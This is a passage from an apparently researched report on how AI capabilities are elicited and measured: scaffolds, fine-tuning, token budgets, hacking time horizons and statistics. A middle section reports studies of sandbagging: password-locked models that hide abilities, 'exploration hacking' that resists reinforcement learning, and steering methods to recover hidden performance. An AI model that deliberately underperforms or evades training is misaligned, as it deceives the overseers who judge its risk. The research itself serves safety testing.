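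The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, which could account for part of the difference, and Starace kept the models' reasoning modes off to control costs. Still, scores also differed between scaffolds in other comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. The benchmark's broken tasks can't explain that difference by themselves, because both runs used the same model.

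A simple scaffold can work nearly as well as an elaborate one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified with a minimal scaffold and 77.6% with a full-featured one. But a scaffold that suits one model may handicap another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, and finds a reliability of 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, with wide uncertainty around the low figure. It recommends testing with several scaffolds when the claim is about the model itself. For a claim about a finished product, the scaffold that customers get is the right one to test.

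**Picking the best of several answers.** If a model solves a task on one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This only helps if someone can recognise the right answer. That is easy when the task is to find a secret code, but the student with the blank gel would have to try the ten suggestions at the bench. A test that counts a pass if any of ten attempts succeeds therefore overstates how useful the model is to people who have no similar way to check its answers.

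If testers can't check which answers are correct, they can take the most common one. This works if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. When Wallace and colleagues tried it on two biology tests, accuracy didn't improve. Testers can also have a second model rate the answers. This needs no extra access, but it can fail if the second model rates fluent mistakes above correct answers.

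**Several copies working together.** Copies of a model can divide up a task, criticise each other's work or debate an answer. Any tester who can build a scaffold can do this, but running more copies costs more, and copies of the same model may have the same weaknesses. In Starace's experiment, the planner, actor and rater together did better than the simple loop on the harder questions with Anthropic's models, but not with Google's or OpenAI's.

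In **supervised fine-tuning**, testers collect tasks with good answers, called demonstrations, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) to make answers like those more likely. They need the weights or a training service from the developer, and many outside testers have neither. A few demonstrations may be enough if the model already has the ability, but if the demonstrations are poor, the model may learn to do the task poorly.

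In **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to write demonstrations, but the testers need access to train the model, a grader they can trust and a lot of computing power. The method fails if the model never produces a good answer, because there is nothing to reinforce. It can also teach the model to exploit mistakes in the grader.

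Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and computer security. Its scores rose on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. The trained model beat OpenAI's older o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. It remained below the experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on these results.

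### The UK protocol as a procedure

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which describes a checklist for its own teams. The institute admits that elicitation is "part science, part craft" and that methods often transfer badly between models and tasks. A year later came more specific advice, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the government guidance mentioned above. For the company with the troubleshooting test, the two documents together suggest this procedure:

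1. **Establish a baseline.** Run the model with a plain prompt and record the score and settings. Without this, the team can't tell whether its later work helped.
2. **Run a pilot.** Decide what comparison the experiment will make, then try it on a few questions and read every answer. The Network suggests two to five. This is also the time to check the model against published scores, since a hosting company may be running a degraded copy.
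3. **Separate development tasks from test tasks.** Use one group to improve prompts and scaffolds and keep the other for the final score. Nobody should look at the test tasks during tuning.
4. **Repair gross failures.** Read transcripts for misunderstood instructions, broken tools, wrongly formatted answers and quiet refusals. Fix these before spending days on finer adjustments.
5. **Improve the set-up and record everything.** Work through prompts, tools and scaffolds, and write down what the team tried, including what didn't help. Then run the test tasks with the chosen settings.

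The separation in step 3 matters because the more prompts evaluators try, the more likely one is to score well by luck. If forty prompts are equally good, one will still score highest, and its score on those questions will be too high. The Network calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. For a company trying to rule out a danger, a score that is too high is safer than one that is too low, but it makes a comparison with another model unfair.

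As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With only fifty questions, that would leave 10 to 15 for the score, and a single answer would move it by 7 to 10 percentage points. When good questions are scarce, it probably makes more sense to tune on similar questions that take less work to write and save most of the good ones for the final score.

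UK AISI asks researchers to report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat them. These reports also help outside readers interpret a low score. A score of 30% is weak evidence that the model can't troubleshoot a gel if researchers tried only two prompts, but better evidence if they spent weeks on varied attempts. Without a record of the attempts, readers can't tell which they did.

### Where "five to twenty times" came from

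UK AISI supports its case for careful elicitation by noting that the gains can be comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute. The figure comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), apparently the same review of 16 methods that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cited.

To compare improvements on different benchmarks in a common unit, Davidson and colleagues defined the compute-equivalent gain as *C′*/*C*, where *C* is the compute used to train a model and *C′* is the compute it would have taken to reach the improved score by training a bigger model instead. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about twenty times as much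 training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

The original numbers were thresholds. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often had only enough data to calculate a minimum gain. They warned that a gain on one benchmark might not carry over to others. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, had a gain above 3,900 on instruction-following and none on many other language tests.

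The 2023 figure is best treated as historical because it describes models from the GPT-3 era, when step-by-step reasoning, tool use and even following instructions were additions to a basic model. Developers now build much of this into their models before release, so testers in 2026 get it without special effort. Starace's results suggest that the remaining gap may still be large, but testers can't use the 2023 figure to estimate its size.

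### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

It is hard to judge an elicitation technique when nobody knows what the model can do. To create models with known hidden abilities, Greenblatt and colleagues trained them to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover, and the team then tried to recover it without the password.

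Most of the locked models were DeepSeek and Mistral models with about 7 billion weights. The main tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. On bug explanations, scores rose quickly but stayed well below what the models scored with the password.

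The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model did better than that model, but often much worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and say their result weakens the evidence such a test can provide.

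Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the ability to write code and explain bugs, but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model too weak to produce many correct solutions. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning failed because it had no correct answers to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues followed with *The Elicitation Game* (2025), which compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on multiple-choice questions and programming. Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Besides passwords, the team used a tougher lock called circuit-breaking, which reroutes the activations each time the model runs. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could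 recover hidden abilities but steering could not, and for programming only fine-tuning worked.

Le and colleagues think steering failed because researchers had been shifting the activations instead of setting them to the right value. They found the direction *v* in which a model's activations differed between answering honestly and holding back. They then replaced each activation *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *tv*, which sets the component of *h* along *v* to *t*, its value when the model answers honestly.

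In one small model, the value was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Performance stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero moves it only 29% of the way, which explains why that simpler edit recovered just 26% of the hidden performance.

Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the method recovered 94–101% of the difference between locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions. On three of the locked models Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed against circuit-breaking. It also needs examples of the model's activations from when it performs honestly. The researchers could get these with the password, but a tester who has never seen the model at its best may have none.

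Fine-tuning can also restore hidden performance in larger models. Taylor and colleagues tested two locked models based on Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. Training on one correct demonstration of the task restored the hidden performance in both, while training them not to refuse restored none of it. Demonstrations of a different task helped with the model that underperformed on many tasks, but not with the one that underperformed only on a hacking competition. On that competition, one demonstration raised the score by about 35 points and the password raised it by only 13, so the training must have done more than remove the lock. Some models that weren't locked also improved. It therefore isn't always clear whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or added to one.

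*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (late 2026) still describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted way to recover hidden ability. However, none of the locked models described here was a frontier model, and researchers built every lock themselves. Abilities that are missing for other reasons may be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues found a hint of this in a toy experiment, where models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock.

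### When a low score can rule an ability out

Suppose the company fine-tunes its model on troubleshooting and the score stays at 30%. The company would like to conclude that the model can't do much better. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets out what would have to be true for that conclusion to hold.

The training tasks have to bring out the same underperformance as the test tasks. Suppose a company has ten dangerous tasks, trains a model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test half, training may never correct the behaviour. Taylor and colleagues' hacking example suggests that this can happen. Making the two halves more alike would help, but the model might then learn the skill during training, and the test would detect an ability that the company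 had just taught it.

Training also has to penalise poor performance. Human demonstrations must therefore be at least as good as what the model could do by itself, and human graders must be able to recognise a better answer. Both requirements become harder to meet as models overtake the people testing them. Training a model to work like people could make it worse even if people outperform it overall, because a different way of working may suit it better. Redwood Research points to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did.

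Finally, training has to remove the behaviour it penalises. A handful of demonstrations may be too few to do this. If the model underperforms very rarely, correcting it barely changes its average error, so training may leave the problem in place. Training may also fail to elicit some abilities, such as learning on the job over a month, when its tasks last only days. With reinforcement learning, the model may avoid the attempts that training would reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this. Some kept their abilities hidden through reinforcement learning, although supervised fine-tuning recovered them.

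Redwood Research also considers whether a model could deliberately interfere with how training changes it, but doubts that this would be easy. It is more worried about ordinary failures and regards the strength of elicitation as "a messy empirical question". Password-locked models are a good way to study that question, but they can show only whether a technique recovers an ability that researchers already know about, so they can't reveal whether a model is capable of more than anyone has seen.

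The experiments give the company some reason to trust a low score after fine-tuning on good demonstrations, especially if it has also tried other techniques. The company can find plenty of people to write demonstrations of troubleshooting a blank gel. But a low score would be much weaker evidence on a task that no expert can do well.

### Matching a realistic user or attacker

A company worried about misuse needs to know what likely misusers could get the model to do, and may not need to find the model's absolute limit. Redwood Research gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors standing in for terrorists acting alone. The contractors probably have more skill and labour between them, and they can also use any better prompt or scaffold that gets published. If the contractors can't get the model to do something dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either.

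To make such a comparison, UK AISI considers an attacker's skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing budget. What attackers can do also depends on their access to the model. If it runs only on the company's servers and the company offers no fine-tuning, outsiders can write prompts and build scaffolds but can't retrain it. A strong team testing a version that doesn't refuse should be able to match most of these outsiders. The company can also repeat the test as techniques improve, and add safeguards if the results become more worrying.

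It is harder to set an upper limit on what a downloadable model can do. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. This demanding standard makes their results more informative than a test of the released version alone. But their team had to stand in for everyone who would ever download gpt-oss, including people using methods that didn't exist in 2025. As Redwood Research says, no developer can imitate the entire machine-learning research community, and OpenAI can't recall the copies if someone finds a better method.

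Matching the user works well when the developer knows roughly who the users are and keeps control of the model. It doesn't address the risk that a model will underperform in a test and do better once released, because the users' skill isn't the limit in that case. For a buyer, matching the user can mean less elicitation. A law firm deciding whether to buy a model should test it with the prompts and software its lawyers will use. The firm would learn little about what it was buying from a score that took three weeks of engineering to reach.

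OpenAI acknowledged that elicitation is incomplete when it revised its safety rules in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*). The rules treat any one-time elicitation effort as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use (quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). AI Lab Watch objects that the whole point of testing for dangerous abilities is to find an upper bound. The objection is fair, since a company can't conclude that a model is safe from a lower bound alone. It also needs an argument about how much more ability others could elicit, or a margin for what its testers missed.

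Davidson and colleagues proposed such a margin in 2023. Under their "safety buffer", safeguards would take effect at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous. It is hard to decide how wide the margin should be. In Starace's experiment, the choice of scaffold changed Opus's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by 6 on the same questions, so a margin that was ample for GPT-5.5 could have been far too small for Opus.

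## Choosing how much computing a model may use on each task

The company that tested its model on fifty software flaws stopped each attempt at two million tokens. With that limit, even a model with good prompts and a good scaffold can run out of tokens before it finishes a task.

A model can use extra inference compute serially, in one long attempt that leaves room to explore and fix mistakes, or in parallel, in many separate attempts. These can give different results even when the total compute is the same. Suppose a model always needs about 20 million tokens to solve a task. One attempt with 20 million tokens may succeed, but ten attempts with two million each will almost certainly all fail. Real tasks seem to behave roughly like this. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues find in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens needed for success varies fairly little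 between runs of the same task.

A fixed token cap tends to cut off the longest tasks first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any tested model used to solve it. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, longer tasks generally took more tokens. Under a two-million-token cap, a model might make a full attempt at a ten-minute task but only start a ten-hour one.

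It is less clear how quickly the number of tokens needed grows with task length. AISI gives a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, but doesn't specify whether it predicts tokens from human time or the reverse. If it predicts tokens, a task 60 times as long should need at most 60 times as many. But AISI also says that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens and an hour-long one needs millions. That is roughly 1,000 times as many tokens for a task 60 times as long, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. If the law instead predicts human time from tokens, the same figures imply an exponent of about 0.6, which is closer to the published range but still below it.

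Inverting a fitted exponent is unreliable when the data are scattered. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) predicts tokens from human time on mathematical puzzles, and for GPT-5.4 finds an exponent of 0.644 with an *R*² of 0.541. In an ordinary straight-line fit to logarithms, the exponents in the two directions multiply to *R*², so a fit predicting human time from tokens would give about 0.84, not the 1.55 obtained by inverting 0.644. The same data can produce an exponent below 1 in both directions. Until AISI publishes the details, its exponent and rounded token counts are not a good basis for setting a budget.

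### Seven benchmarks with much larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), from the institute, is the broadest test so far of what evaluations miss under ordinary computing limits. The researchers tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They used SWE-bench Pro, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam without its multiple-choice questions, TerminalBench (jobs at a computer's command line) and the hard part of HealthBench (medical conversations graded against doctors' checklists). They also included existing data from two hacking tests, one in which ten models attempted 71 short tasks and another in which five models attempted a single long simulated attack.

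On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted every task five times with feedback and five times without. With feedback, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Without feedback, it was told only that its answer had been saved. In both conditions, it could submit up to 999 times, but the attempt ended sooner if it ran out of tokens or a second model judged that it had given the same answer three times in a row. When an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. On the hacking tests, each model also made five attempts per task, but only with feedback.

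The result is a capability curve, which gives the average score after any number of tokens. For pass-or-fail tasks, this is the share of attempts that have produced a right answer by then. The table compares the largest budget in common use with the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried. Gains are in percentage points, averaged over the six models and both conditions. The last column is the gain divided by log₁₀ of the ratio between the two budgets, which gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget and allows comparison across benchmarks.

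| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tried (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

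Scores rose about as little on TerminalBench as on SWE-bench Pro, but the TerminalBench budget also grew little. All six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at ten million tokens, as were all ten models tested on the short hacking tasks at 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues set a low bar for "still improving", however: a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling. On the hacking tasks, two more successes in 355 attempts during that doubling would be enough. The FrontierMath gain rests on only twelve problems and varied widely between models. The two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

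On SWE-bench Pro, the models averaged 67% at the largest budget. The curve may be flat partly because some of the benchmark's tasks are broken. AISI also reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between one and ten million tokens, but most of that lies within budgets that testers already use.

All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. One plausible reason is that a medical conversation gives a model nothing to run or check. Almost every attempt ended because the model had begun to repeat itself, and at most 0.5% used up the ten million tokens allowed. The flat curve therefore shows that this simple set-up had stopped producing better answers. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that a different scaffold might do better.

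They also used the same data to compare one long attempt with ten shorter ones that split the largest budget. Ten attempts raised the share of tasks solved at least once by 28 percentage points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 to 6 on the other three benchmarks. On those three, which involve tools, splitting the budget helped only near the largest budgets tested. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

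The HealthBench gain is probably too high, because the grader is noisy and a task counts as solved if any of the ten attempts gets a good enough grade. A lucky grade can turn a failure into a success, while an unlucky one often does no harm. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they are about as often too generous as too harsh, but that would be true of an average, not of the best of ten attempts.

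### When nobody can say whether the answer is right

A test that gives a model feedback overstates what the model can do for people who can't check its work, as does a test that counts the best of ten answers. The size of the overstatement depends on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the computing budget above the usual level improved scores by 15.5 percentage points with feedback and 8.3 without. On FrontierMath, the gains were 11.9 and 11.4 points, so feedback made little difference there.

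Even the figures without feedback are generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-bench Pro. A small pilot suggested that another model could often pick out the right submission, but this may stop helping as the number of submissions grows. METR (2026), in a July review of ways to measure ability, cites earlier work in which the usual methods of choosing between answers stopped improving after several hundred samples.

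For the student with the blank gel, it is therefore fairer to score the last answer than the best one. Software and formal proofs are different because the user can run the program or check the proof. An intruder also usually finds out whether a break-in has worked, so feedback in a hacking test is fairly realistic, although each failure on a defended network might set off an alarm.

### Hacking at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

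AISI summarises its hacking results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. AISI estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. At 80% reliability, one recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the frontier in mid-2026, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

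Suppose a government plans to require new safeguards once models can reliably do hacking work that would take an expert eight hours. An official who has only the 2.5-million-token estimate would put the frontier at two hours, two doublings short of that threshold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the horizon at that budget had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, so the official would conclude that about nine months remain to prepare. Given the 50-million-token estimate instead, the official would conclude that the frontier had already passed eight hours.

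The two officials would also disagree about the pace of progress. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend shows about 60% more doublings in the same period at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so growth that takes eight months on the first official's trend takes five on the second's.

An attacker could afford to use 50 million tokens on one task, though the first official might object that nobody would. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, puts the average cost of an attempt at that limit at around $10 and the maximum below $60. An expert paid $100 an hour would cost $800 for the eight-hour task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing a model's cost with a human's in this way. If a model uses more tokens only because the task is bigger, its cost stays at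 about the same fraction of the human cost, and people can go on using it for longer tasks. If that fraction keeps rising, the gains will eventually cost more than hiring someone. The hacking attempts still cost far less than an expert, so the second official has the better estimate of what a paying attacker could do.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain, however, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, with few timed human attempts at any of them. In May, AISI said it kept the 2.5-million-token cap because success rates without it were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate". A different way of fitting the curve later produced an estimate, but the suite still had too few long tasks. The steeper trend probably depends heavily on the newest models, whose estimates are least certain.

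The time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to the tokens a model needs, and a token cap does not always prevent models from solving the longest tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

The small-budget estimates may also be too low. For this comparison, AISI counts an attempt as a failure if it hasn't succeeded by 2.5 million tokens, even if it was allowed far more. METR points out that someone with a week for a job works differently from someone with a day, and a model that knows its budget might too. A model told that it had only 2.5 million tokens might hurry and do better than these estimates, which would narrow the gap. METR doesn't know how large the effect is.

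The evidence is better for the direction than for the exact horizons. In the March tests, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. In longer simulated attacks on whole networks, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models made more progress with larger budgets, up to the largest tried, and that the people running them needed no special skill to get this gain.

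Larger token budgets have helped less on other kinds of work. METR (2026) reported in February that quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's budget on its software tasks, to 32 million tokens, barely changed the model's time horizon. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levels off at some number of tokens in every release period it examined. The largest useful budget has grown over time, but MIRI found no consistent trend in how much models gain per token.

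This last finding conflicts with AISI's claim that newer models benefit more from extra tokens. The June study partly supports both. Once models had begun to solve tasks, newer ones improved faster with extra tokens on TerminalBench, FrontierMath and the short hacking tasks, but McFadyen and colleagues found little sign of this on the other three benchmarks they checked. Testers therefore can't assume that a token budget is large enough because it was ample for last year's model or for a different benchmark.

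### Testing at several budgets

The company with the fifty software flaws could raise its limit to 50 million tokens, tell the model the limit, and make five attempts at each task. If the company records how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, one set of runs gives the whole curve of success rate against tokens used. A few extra attempts with a stated limit of two million would show whether the model works differently under a lower limit.

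Suppose 56% of the 250 attempts have succeeded by two million tokens, 64% by ten million, 70% by 25 million and 74% by 50 million. The company should publish all four figures and add that the curve was still rising, since the last doubling brought ten more successes. The 74% is therefore a lower bound on the model's success rate, even with this scaffold. If the curve had been flat from ten million onward, the company could say that more tokens alone were unlikely to help, but it would first need to check that the attempts hadn't stopped early for another reason, such as a time limit or the model repeating itself.

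Readers also need to know what the limits were, whether the model received feedback, how many times it could submit, and which submission counted. Developers often leave this out. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 sources describing how these benchmarks were run gave no token limit.

Evaluation reports should give the cost alongside the score. At $10 an attempt, the 250 attempts would cost $2,500, and with 185 successes that is about $13.50 per success. AISI and the security company Irregular, which ran the March tests with it, suggest calculating the cost per success at several budgets. It should fall at first, as more attempts succeed, and then rise as the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for a buyer. A company that wants to rule out a danger should test at higher budgets too, because an attacker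 with a valuable target may not care about efficiency.

The computing needed grows quickly as tasks get harder. On its hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points, so steady gains require exponentially more tokens. Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's post *Optimal stopping*, which introduces a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, the tool saved 57–97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. It requires more data when successes are very rare, which matters in safety tests because a single success may be the key finding. The tool reduces the number of attempts but does not shorten each one.

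Testers would like to predict the results of runs that use a lot of computing from runs that use little, but nobody can yet do this reliably. *EdgeBench* (2026), which tracks models as they work on 134 tasks, offers some encouragement. It finds that progress on single tasks is irregular but that the average follows a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time. However, the early part of such a curve looks much the same whether it will level off soon at a low score or later at a high one.

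Jorgensen and colleagues tried to predict performance task by task. They could tell successive generations of models apart with just 20 runs, each cut off at one million tokens. The full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But new models solved some tasks that earlier ones couldn't, and those successes were hard to predict. A company limited to the short runs may be able to show that its new model is stronger than the last one, but it can't use them to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

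## Working out what a set of scores shows

A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks would probably solve a slightly different number of another 100 tasks of the same kind. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one such set to the next. For a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score is a 95% confidence interval, and ranges calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of evaluations. Here the interval is 60% plus or minus 9.6 points, or roughly 50% to 70%.

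The company that tested its model on fifty software flaws had a policy of restricting any model that passed more than half of the tasks. Its model passed 28, or 56%, with an interval from 42% to 70%. The 50% cut-off is well inside that interval, so chance would often decide whether a model with a true pass rate near 50% was released with restrictions. More tasks would help, but halving the standard error takes four times as many.

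### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model solves 65 tasks from a separate set of 100. The two standard errors combine to √(4.9² + 4.8²), about 6.8 points, so the second model's lead is 5 points plus or minus 13.4. It could be anywhere from 8 points worse than the first model to 18 points better.

If both models attempt the same 100 tasks, an unusually easy set helps both of them, and much of the luck cancels out. The comparison then depends on the tasks that only one of them solves. Suppose the second model solves *b* = 10 tasks that the first fails, and the first solves *c* = 5 that the second fails. The standard error of the difference is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, which is 3.8 points. The interval now runs from −2.5 to 12.5 points, so the second model still might not be better. Separate samples would have needed over 300 tasks each to be this precise, though. With 400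 shared tasks and the same proportions, the interval would be 1.2 to 8.8 points, which is decent evidence that the second model is better.

Pairing reduces the standard error most when both models tend to fail the same tasks. If their results had differed on 45 tasks instead of 15, the standard error would have been 6.7 points, almost as large as with separate samples. Readers can't calculate the paired standard error from two total scores, so evaluators should publish the result for each task, replacing the task's name with a number if the content is secret. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends ways to run and report language-model tests that reduce this kind of noise.

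### No successes in thirty tries

The usual formula for the standard error fails when a model never succeeds. For 0 out of 30 it gives zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model can't do the task. It makes more sense to work out how high the true success rate could be before thirty straight failures would be surprising. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, it fails all thirty with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, which is therefore the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence. For *n* tries without a success, the limit is approximately 3/*n*. Getting it below 1% takes 299 such tries.

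A success rate of a few percent can matter a lot to someone who can keep trying. If tries are independent, a model with a 5% chance of success on each would fail every try in about one in five evaluations of 30 tries. Over 50 tries, it would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). An intruder who only has to get in once, and whose failures nobody notices, would probably succeed with a model that had looked harmless in testing.

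A buyer usually needs to know whether a model will nearly always do a task correctly, while a safety team needs to know whether it can ever do it. A model that processes an invoice correctly 95% of the time has only about an 8% chance of getting fifty in a row right.

The 92% figure assumes that the model has a 5% chance, on each try, of solving the particular task the intruder cares about. But a model could also average 5% across a whole test by always solving one task in twenty and never solving the rest, in which case fifty tries at one task are no better than a single try. Real models seem to fall in between. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours every time it tried them, and failed another third every time. Repeated attempts would help only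 with the rest.

### Related tasks and repeated attempts

Similar tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If *n* tasks come in families of *m*, and results within a family have a correlation of *ρ*, the tasks provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For example, the 100 tasks might come in ten families of ten, with each family made up of variations on the same kind of password flaw. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 18 independent tasks, and the interval around 60% would widen from 9.6 points on each side to about 22.5.

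Repeated attempts at one task are often even more alike. When the company used the largest budget and ran five attempts at each of its fifty flaws, 74% of the attempts succeeded. Treating these as 250 independent results gives a standard error of 2.8 points. If attempts at the same flaw have a correlation of 0.7, they give only as much information as about 66 independent results, and the standard error is 5.4 points. A hundred attempts per flaw would measure precisely how well the model does on these fifty flaws, but the company wants to know how well it does on flaws that haven't been tested, which requires a larger sample of flaws.

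A hierarchical model deals with all of this at once by estimating how much scores vary between attempts at a task, between tasks in a family and between families. The AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a framework of this kind, HiBayES, which the institute introduced in May 2025 for evaluations with a layered structure. "Bayes" means the analysis starts with a provisional range of plausible values and updates it with the data.

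The effect is largest in small families. Suppose the model succeeds on 20% of tasks overall and, given how much the families differ, this average counts as much as eight tasks of evidence. In a family where the model solved one task out of two, the estimate is (1 + 0.2 × 8)/(2 + 8), or 26%, instead of the raw 50%. In a family where it solved ten out of twenty, the estimate is 41%, because twenty tasks give more evidence that the family is easier for the model.

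This method corrects the false precision that comes from counting related results as independent, and it keeps small families from producing extreme estimates. The drawback for a safety team is that if the model is unusually good at one rare kind of attack and the test has only two examples of it, the method will pull that estimate down toward the average. The transcripts of those two examples are worth reading whatever the estimate is.

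### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which AISI later used to measure hacking ability. The hours in a time horizon are how long a skilled person would need for the task, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

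The model being tested then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a March note, METR (2026) gives the formula, which can be rearranged as

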